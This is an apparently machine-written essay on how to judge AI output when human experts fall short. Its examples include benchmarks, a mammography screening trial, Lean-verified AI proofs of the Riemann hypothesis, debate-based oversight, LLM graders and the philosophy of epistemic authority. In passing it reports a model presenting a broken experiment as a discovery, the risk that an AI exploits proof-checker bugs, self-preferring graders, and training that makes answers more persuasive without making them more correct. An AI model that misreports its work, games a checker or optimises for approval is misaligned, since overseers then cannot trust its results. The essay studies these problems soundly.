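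A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that the work was usable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all. An employer who replaced a professional with the model would care much more about catastrophic failures than about minor flaws such as untidy slides.

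The tasks also came with full instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. People at work often have to find missing details for themselves. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that experts devised the GDPval tasks, whereas another benchmark uses projects that freelancers actually did.

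Newer models score far higher on the public GDPval tasks, though their scores may not be comparable with those human graders gave in 2025. On a leaderboard from the company Mercor, Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% on the original tasks and Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6%. On Mercor's own extended version, Grok drops to 61.8% and Fable to 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder. Developers may also have tuned their models to the public tasks, some more than others.

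### An employer's standard

A model can beat one person's attempt at a task without doing the task well enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that graders used lists of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

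Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The missing 35% could also be the hardest part. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this result as an important discovery about those models. A grader who checked only whether the report was complete and well written might have given it a good mark.

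A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. A model can therefore score higher than other models on benchmarks and still not meet one employer's standard.

Part of the result comes from how Epoch chose its tasks. Before the October report, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The standard also describes what Epoch expects, which may differ from what its employees deliver in a first draft. Some of the standard is house style. Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered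 graph after receiving many examples of Epoch's designs, and an organisation with different tastes might have minded less.

These are reasons not to treat 65% as a measure of how close AI is to replacing researchers in general. The test can still be useful to Epoch, which wants to know what it can delegate and is a good judge of what it needs.

### Waiting to see who develops cancer

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening and then followed the patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a program first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence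 model for screen-reading*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some have grown since the screening, and others were already there but the radiologists missed them. An answer key made by those radiologists would list all these women as healthy. The researchers could count the cancers found at screening straight away but had to wait two years to count the interval cancers.

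*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). That is 12% fewer, but with numbers this small the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the reduction was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes.

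The trial found a clearer difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly got a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups. It is worth checking where the difference in sensitivity comes from. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, the sensitivity is therefore

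6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case finding them early could help, but some might never have caused trouble. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to settle this, and every extra cancer found raises the sensitivity figure, whether or not finding it helped the patient.

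MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, so it doesn't show that a program is better than a radiologist. With AI, the radiologists did 44% less reading, and the trial ruled out the increase in missed cancers that it was designed to rule out. For a health service short of radiologists, this is probably more useful than knowing how the program would do alone. The radiologists were doing their ordinary jobs with real patients, and neither they nor the program's makers made the final decision about who had cancer.

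### Claims that AI outperforms doctors

Most claims about AI and doctors have had much weaker support than this. Healthcare in Europe reported on a review of ten years of studies comparing deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. The review found two randomised trials and 81 non-randomised studies, only six of which took place in a real clinical setting. On average, the studies compared AI with four experts. Fortune (2020) reported that 77 of the non-randomised studies compared AI with doctors in their abstracts, and that 23 of those called the AI "superior".

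Four experts are too few to represent a profession. The five Stanford specialists in the MYCIN study received approval ratings ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, so a program rated at 55% would have scored higher than some of them and lower than others.

How AI compares with radiologists also depends on the setting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review in which AI scored 0.87 at reading mammograms and radiologists scored 0.81. Those figures come from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of images for research. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes, the two did about equally well. This may be because radiologists do better when they have their usual information and a real patient depends on the result.

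Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, argue that the evidence for many such claims is unconvincing or poorly reported, and that the claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. They offer guidance for authors, journal editors and peer reviewers to use alongside existing rules for reporting medical studies of machine learning. Their paper is a critical comment, not a systematic count, so it doesn't establish what share of the claims are wrong, and the conclusion of a badly reported comparison may still be right.

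Philosophers need to be careful here too, because many of their arguments start from a machine that is more accurate than experts. Lange, for instance, writes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts and uses this to motivate the idea of artificial authorities. He cites Drogt and colleagues and Lebovitz and colleagues only in a footnote. His argument about what to do with a superior source could still be sound, but whether a doctor has such a source depends on how the machine was compared with experts.

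A doctor can't do much with a company's claim that its program for checking moles "outperforms dermatologists". She learns more if the company says that the program found 92 of 100 melanomas that pathologists later confirmed, that 30 dermatologists found 85 on average, and that both raised the same number of false alarms. If the company adds that the dermatologists had one minute per photograph and no other information, she can see that they lacked information she can get by feeling the mole, looking at the rest of the patient's skin, and asking him whether the mole has changed since last year.

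## Judging machines that outperform their judges

Suppose the mole program begins to detect early melanomas from a pattern that no dermatologist has noticed. An answer key made by dermatologists would hide this success. A biopsy could reveal it, just as laboratory measurements did for AlphaFold. But people often have no such test and must rely on the best judges they can find. This creates a problem:

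1. Judges can show that an answer is right only as far as they can tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. Machines now produce some answers that are beyond this limit.
3. For those answers, the judges' agreement doesn't measure correctness.

Goldman's rule for experts shows how a judge's approval becomes weaker evidence as questions get harder. On a routine question, a good judge might approve of 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19. On a harder question, she might approve of 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so her approval multiplies the odds by only 1.4. If right and wrong answers look equally plausible to her, her approval doesn't change the odds.

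Human judges can still assess some very advanced work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems and passed at least one solution for seven of the ten problems. However, a test like this can only include problems that someone has already solved.

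Two of the proposed remedies depend on the second premise being false. Mathematicians point out that people can often check an answer they could never have found, and AI researchers hope to help judges assess more than they could alone. Others accept both premises and replace the human judges with machines. This assumes that the machines can tell right answers from wrong ones where people can't.

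### When checking is easier than finding

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work. If you try the prime numbers in order, the first that divides it is 83, the 23rd. But if someone tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how they found it.

In some research, people can judge an answer that a machine was better at finding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI system that solved a prominent problem in mathematics using a construction that experts had missed. A group of mathematicians that included Noga Alon and Tim Gowers could still check the proof, and they simplified it.

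Other proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge said that versions in ordinary writing ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading one line of the Lean proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

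A Lean proof starts from a few axioms and proceeds in steps so small that each follows by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, lets you go from "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4" to "12 is even". A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The check works even if nobody can say why the author took a particular step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but usually leave it to a computer because there are so many steps.

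A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Human experts check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

### What people still had to judge

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He listed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI has written:

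- Does the formal statement match what people meant?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove that statement, or has someone quietly changed a definition or added an axiom?
- Does the proof exploit a mistake in Lean itself?

A computer alone can't settle the first question, whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a different mistake could make a statement too easy to prove. If its author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

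Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it.

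The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported this statement long before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

The other questions needed powerful computers more than expert judgement. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported that compiling the proof required about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Dozens of people compiled it. Volunteers also wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

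The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that programmers used to run several checkers, hoping they wouldn't all have the same bug. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it in nearly 28 minutes.

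If the proof about con-leche were false, it would have had to get past several programs that different people wrote in different programming languages, so there is very little reason to doubt it. A sceptic can still ask who checked the proof, and then who checked the checker, which is the same kind of chain that Durán and Formanek couldn't bring to an end for simulations.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks of a proof that Claude helped to find. Claude also helped with the checks, which may seem circular, but it only helped run the programs, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks without it.

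### What the check doesn't cover

A formal proof can pass its check even when the written argument that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example from school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because setting x to 0 gives −1 instead of 1. Asked to turn the faulty proof into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

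They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper is stronger than its counterpart in Lean. They claim only that the check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Torres points out that Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because he released no written version.

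### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same results, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to Rubinstein, the theorems match the original word for word, and six kernels accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run.

Shortening the proof added little to the case that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was already about as strong as such a case can be. By Humphreys's definition, the steps of the original were essentially opaque to any one reader, but a determined reader could get through every step of the shorter version. At one line every ten seconds, the compact edition would take about 26 working days to read and the readable one about 104.

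She still might not understand the proof, as Creel warned about people who check a program step by step. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The 22 November version had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, though the Lean proof has no such gaps. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

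### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had already argued about a proof that nobody could read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. They listed well over a thousand map fragments and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. The computer then showed, for each fragment, that the smallest map needing five colours couldn't contain it, so no such map exists. Appel and Haken later wrote that this use of computers rather dismayed mathematicians who hadn't followed the work.

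The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through it and see for herself that it works. Nobody can do this with the computer's part of the proof. Mathematicians believe that part because they believe the machine worked properly, and Tymoczko thought this made that part more like the result of an experiment.

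Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon. When Simon's proofs become too long to publish, he assures his colleagues that he has checked the details himself. They accept this because of his prestige, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

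Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is one way for people to find out that they have a proof, but was never part of what makes something a proof. On his view, using a computer changes how mathematicians check proofs without changing what a proof is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) connects the dispute with Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and suggests that some of the supposed problems can be dissolved.

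Teller's view fits the Riemann proof well. The checkers accepted a proof in the strictest sense, whether or not anyone can survey it. But Tymoczko was right that most people's reason for believing the proof is partly empirical, because they rely on programs having run correctly. This matters less than he suggested, since reading a long proof is also a physical process that can go wrong, and a tired referee is less reliable than six kernels.

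Appel and Haken devised the plan of their proof themselves and left only the checking of cases to the computer. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could explain the whole argument when he released it. Mathematicians therefore understood less well why this theorem is true, but they had better grounds for believing it. The proof had passed several general checkers that anyone can run, whereas in 1976 mathematicians had to trust programs written for a single purpose.

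De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, see this as a serious loss. They argue that a proof is special because, at least in principle, you can go through it yourself and so have a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who runs a checker has more to go on than Simon's colleagues had, but she has to trust the programmers. In practice, mathematicians who use each other's theorems often trust other people too. Her real loss is the ideas she would get from following a proof, which matter for more than deciding whether to believe the theorem.

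### An answer without its route

*No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* quotes a February 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* in which Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination: "You miss all the benefits of the journey itself." Mathematicians who spend years on a problem usually develop methods that work on other problems, and they learn which approaches fail and why.

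Navier–Stokes is a good example because the answer alone has little practical use. Engineers and weather forecasters already calculate fluid flows successfully, and a theorem about whether the equations can break down would change little for them. Mathematicians hoped to gain new techniques from trying to solve the problem. On 3 September 2026 Tao warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that OpenAI announced its solution five days later.

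Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that you can't just ask mathematicians for the answers you need and ignore the explanations, because people who lack the understanding can't work out what to ask. The doctor could have the same problem. If the program only tells her which moles are cancerous, she may never think to ask whether a new cream is changing how her patients' moles look.

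In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Riemann proof last, but expected that mathematicians would digest it in time. In his essay on mathematics and AI, he worries that verified proofs will pile up faster than people can make sense of them. Polished writing may not help much, because awkward passages in a human's proof often show readers where the difficulty lies. AI-written proofs tend to give too much space to trivial steps and too little to interesting ones.

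Outside mathematics, checking an answer is only sometimes easier than finding it. If a chatbot suggests a rare disease that a doctor hadn't considered, a genetic test may confirm it within weeks. But if it recommends one of two treatments, and it will take ten years to learn which is better, she has nothing comparable to a proof checker.

### Help for the judges

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may still assess one part of it if someone shows her where to look. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove a more general form of the hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. A mathematician told that a particular step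 is wrong can examine that step without first studying all 940 pages.

A critic program is less useful when it finds nothing. Suppose it raises a convincing objection to 80% of wrong answers, but also to 30% of right ones. It then raises none to 20% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, so the absence of an objection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3.5, which is real evidence but far weaker than a proof check.

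Another approach is to split the task. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct because a computer has checked it. *Turing Agent* (2026) presents an AI system that organises long proofs this way. The system must also track how the parts depend on each other and check that the formal statement still matches the original claim.

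Medical decisions that are correct individually can be wrong in combination. Five specialists might each prescribe the right drug for one of a patient's conditions, but two of the drugs could interact and harm him. Someone has to judge the combination, which may be the hardest part.

AI systems can also debate each other in front of a judge. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about short stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two language models that had the text argued for different answers and could quote passages to support them. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

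These are large improvements, but the judges lacked the text rather than the ability to understand it, so a quotation from the story could settle the question. In a later study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. So debate might well help the doctor with a long medical file that she has no time to read, but it is less likely to help her with a sign of cancer that no dermatologist would recognise.

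Khan and colleagues could measure the improvement because they had the right answers. Nobody has the right answers to questions that are too hard for any human judge, so researchers have to test assisted judging on easier questions and hope it also works on harder ones.

### Machines as graders

A hospital that can't find enough dermatologists to rate its program's reports could use another AI model instead. A proof checker also judges other machines' work, but it applies exact public rules, and anyone can write a second checker to test the first. No such rules determine whether a medical report is good. A language model that grades one relies on whatever it learned in training, which may include preferences unrelated to quality. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

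Even a moderate preference can reverse a result. Suppose a model compares its own reports with a radiologist's, and the radiologist's are better 60% of the time. In a quarter of the comparisons the model picks its own report regardless of quality, and in the rest it picks the better one 80% of the time. Its own reports then win

0.25 + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 58%

of the comparisons, although most of them are worse than the radiologist's.

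Testers could correct for the preference if they knew how strong it was. To measure it, they need some cases where they already know which report is better. If people make that judgment, the test depends on the same human judges the grader was meant to replace. Biopsy results would make the test sound for those cases, but the hospital wants the grader for cases that have no biopsy, and its preferences may be different there. A second model could check the first, but Schliesser points out that people would have to maintain and diagnose the checking machines, which are also opaque. He also expects checking to become harder and more expensive as AI solves the easier problems and people understand the remaining ones less well.

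Machine graders can still be useful for sorting. Tao imagines journals using them to flag papers with missing attributions or incoherent writing, which would save human referees time. He doesn't think passing such a filter can replace a referee's judgement.

### Approval without correctness

Developers also use people's judgements to train AI models. They typically collect ratings of a chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This works well if people can recognise good answers, but otherwise it rewards answers that merely look good to them.

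Tao connects this with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks generative AI is especially likely to cause this problem because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory, rather than for the quality that a satisfactory appearance is supposed to indicate.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 hard questions and gets 50 right, and the judges approve of 60% of both the right and the wrong answers. If training teaches it to write more confidently and hide its weak points, the judges might approve of 90% of its answers even though it still gets only 50 right.

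In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, using difficult reading questions and programming problems, and gave the judges only a few minutes for each answer. After the models were trained, the judges approved more of their answers, but the models weren't right more often. The judges had also become more likely to accept a wrong answer. Without the correct answers to compare with the judges' verdicts, the researchers couldn't have told whether the models were getting better at the task or only at persuading people.

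## What to believe when machine and expert disagree

The mole looks harmless to the doctor, but the program's score for melanoma is 83%. She could set her own opinion aside and accept the program's result, or treat the score as evidence to weigh alongside what she has seen. Philosophers already disagreed about this choice when the authority was human.

### Replacing your own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends *preemption*, the view that you should let an authority's verdict replace your own reasons instead of weighing it with them. For her, someone is an authority for you if you judge, as carefully as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. She accepts that even a GPS system can be authoritative, although she thinks a person who deliberately helps you has authority in a fuller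 sense. Her view could therefore cover the mole program without much change.

You can replace your own reasons with an authority's and still remember them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light, who may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine. If she accepts the authority of the law, she stops because the light is red and gives the hurry and the fine no weight.

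The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an adviser is better than you at picking shares, and you make up your own mind before giving his opinion some extra weight. You do as well as he would when this changes your decision, but worse when you still overrule him. You would therefore do best to follow him every time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green in about 75% of cases, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time.

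### What a disagreement tells the doctor

Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of moles and the program about 90%. Half the moles are cancerous, and the two make unrelated mistakes. Out of 1,000 moles, we should expect:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the program agree on 740 moles and are right on 720 of them, so the probability that they are right when they agree is 0.97. They disagree on 260, and the program is right on 180 of these, a probability of 0.69. If the doctor always follows the program, she will be right on 900 moles. If she follows her own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right on 850.

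Your error rate rises sharply when you overrule the authority, though Raz assumed that it stays the same. The doctor is wrong about 20% of all moles but about 69% of those on which she and the program disagree. This makes Raz's case for following the program even stronger.

However, a doctor who weighs the program's verdict against her own would also side with the program in all 260 cases, because its record is better. As Lackey points out, the track-record argument shows at most that you should always follow an authority, and you can do that by giving its verdict more weight than your own.

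The two views differ about how sure the doctor should be. If she ignores her own opinion, she will be 90% sure of every verdict the machine gives. If she counts it, she will be 97% sure when she and the machine agree and 69% sure when they don't. Weighing both opinions gives her a better idea of when to be careful. At 69%, for example, she might want another test before a surgeon removes a large area of skin.

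She should also sometimes overrule the program. Suppose she recognises a harmless kind of mole that she has seen thousands of times, and she is reliably 95% sure, meaning that she is right 95% of the time when she feels this sure. If the program is still right 90% of the time on such moles and returns "cancer", the probability that she is right is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68.

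If half of her cases are like this, and she is right on 65% of the others, her overall record is still 80%. By trusting herself on the first half and the program on the second, she would judge 925 moles in 1,000 correctly, 25 more than if she always followed the program. But suppose she is no more accurate when she feels confident, and is right on 80% of the moles in both halves. Then the same policy would give her only 850 correct answers. A good deal of the dispute therefore depends on whether she can tell which cases she is good at.

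A defender of preemption can reply that the program is not an authority for her on the moles she knows well, since following it there would not make her more likely to reach the truth. Zagzebski similarly says that if your doctor gives outrageous advice, such as to take 4,000 pills an hour, you may conclude that she isn't an authority after all. Lackey objects that you can find the advice outrageous only by comparing it with other things you know, which is already a kind of weighing. Lackey seems to be right. Preemption gives good results if people make the right exceptions, but they need their own reasons to find them.

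The result also depends on the assumption that half the moles are cancerous. If only one in 20 were, and neither verdict already took this into account, the chance of cancer given the program's "cancer" and the doctor's "harmless" would be about 11%. She should then believe that the mole is probably harmless but still order the biopsy, because 11% is too high a risk to ignore.

### Lange's four exceptions

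Lange thinks some AI systems may count as artificial epistemic authorities, but he rejects what he calls AI Preemptionism, the view that their outputs should replace a user's reasons. A user who knows that a system is very accurate may assume it has already considered everything she knows. A human authority may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns people that something is wrong, but a program often gives no such sign. Christoph Jäger, whose definition of authority Lange uses, objected to preemption for human authorities in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Critics like him worry that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Lange thinks this is worse with an opaque program, because the user gives up her reasons and gets none in return.

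He proposes a *total evidence* view, on which a user adds the system's output to her other reasons. In practice, she should defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds. For the doctor, they might look like this:

- The question lies outside the field in which testers have validated the system. The patient is a child, and the trial included only adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. The clinic has noticed that harmless moles get high scores when there is a ruler in the picture.
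- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. A dermatologist with an equally good record has examined the mole and considers it harmless.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider. The patient has a photograph showing that the mole looked the same twenty years ago.

This view is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because where none of the conditions holds, the doctor defers, much as Zagzebski would advise. It is unclear which condition covers the moles on which the doctor is reliably 95% sure, since she and the program have looked at the same mole. Lange could say that on those moles the doctor is a comparably reliable authority who disagrees.

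The conditions determine when the doctor should stop deferring, but not what she should believe instead. If the odds of cancer start out even, the program's verdict of "cancer" raises them to 9 to 1. If harmless moles are four times as likely as cancerous ones to stay unchanged for twenty years, the old photograph lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1. She has good reason to be less sure, but cancer is still more likely than not. Going back to her own first impression would throw away most of what the program contributed.

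### When both make the same mistakes

The program and the doctor may well share weaknesses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that human and machine judgements may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. The program may also repeat its labellers' mistakes, some of which the doctor may make too.

Suppose the program is still wrong about 100 moles in 1,000 and the doctor about 200. What she should believe depends on how many of the program's mistakes she shares:

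| Program's mistakes that the doctor also makes | Chance they are right when they agree | Chance the program is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 (unrelated mistakes) | 97% | 69% |
| 50 of 100 | 94% | 75% |
| 100 of 100 | 89% | 100% |

Shared mistakes make agreement less reassuring and disagreement a stronger reason to follow the program. In the last row, the doctor never catches a mistake by the program, so she should always defer to it when they disagree. The verdicts they agree on are slightly less reliable than the program's verdicts overall, because the overall figure includes the disagreements, where the program is always right.

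A doctor can lead a chatbot to repeat her own mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) simulated conversations in which a clinician defended a diagnosis to a language model. The model started out right in some conversations and wrong in others. As the title indicates, the clinician's input can push a model toward a right or a wrong answer, which is another reason for the doctor to ask for a diagnosis before she gives her own opinion.

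### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose that a doctor should get a second opinion from another doctor if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts her initial one. If the two diagnoses agree, she doesn't have to do anything more.

Their argument is about responsibility as well as accuracy. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise that they need more evidence. The program can't give reasons for its diagnosis or respond to the doctor's. She would have to accept a diagnosis she can't justify or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss the case. They think she shouldn't just adopt his diagnosis, because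 he can no longer take responsibility for it.

The analogy supports asking someone else, but she would still be foolish to ignore the colleague's opinion, because his record is as good as it was before the accident.

The rule could also improve accuracy. Suppose the second doctor is right 80% of the time too, makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first doctor and the program, and decides whenever they disagree. Together, the three would be right about 928 moles in 1,000, compared with 900 for the program alone, and the hospital would need the second doctor for only 260. But if she repeated the first doctor's opinion half the time, they would be right about only 864. Under these assumptions, the rule is worse than always following the program if she does so more than about 22% of the time. She should therefore examine the mole before she hears what the first doctor or the program concluded.

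Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs a justification as much as disagreement does. Two sources can reach the same diagnosis by coincidence or for different reasons, and the doctor can't find out why the program agreed with her. If agreement also calls for a second doctor, the hospital needs one for every patient and the program saves no time. This worry is serious when the doctor and the program share many mistakes. But the hospital could check a random sample of agreed cases instead of all of them, either by sending them to another doctor or by following up the patients, and measure how often the agreed diagnosis was wrong.

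Another difficulty is that getting a second opinion takes time. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor would rather monitor him closely without treatment, partly out of concern about bleeding. Waiting for another doctor might harm the patient, and that doctor might recommend a third option.

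Pozzi and colleagues think people too often treat such cases as contests over authority. The system may have found a pattern in thousands of similar patients, while the doctor has talked to this one. The disagreement might lead her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. Reconsidering like this is sensible when choosing a treatment, where several options may be reasonable, but it helps less with the mole, which is either cancerous or not.

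Kempt and Nagel's rule also depends on the doctor making her diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt (2021) admits that some doctors may look at the machine's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. He suggests that professional ethics could discourage this, or that designers could build systems that only react to a doctor's diagnosis.

### Experiments with people and AI together

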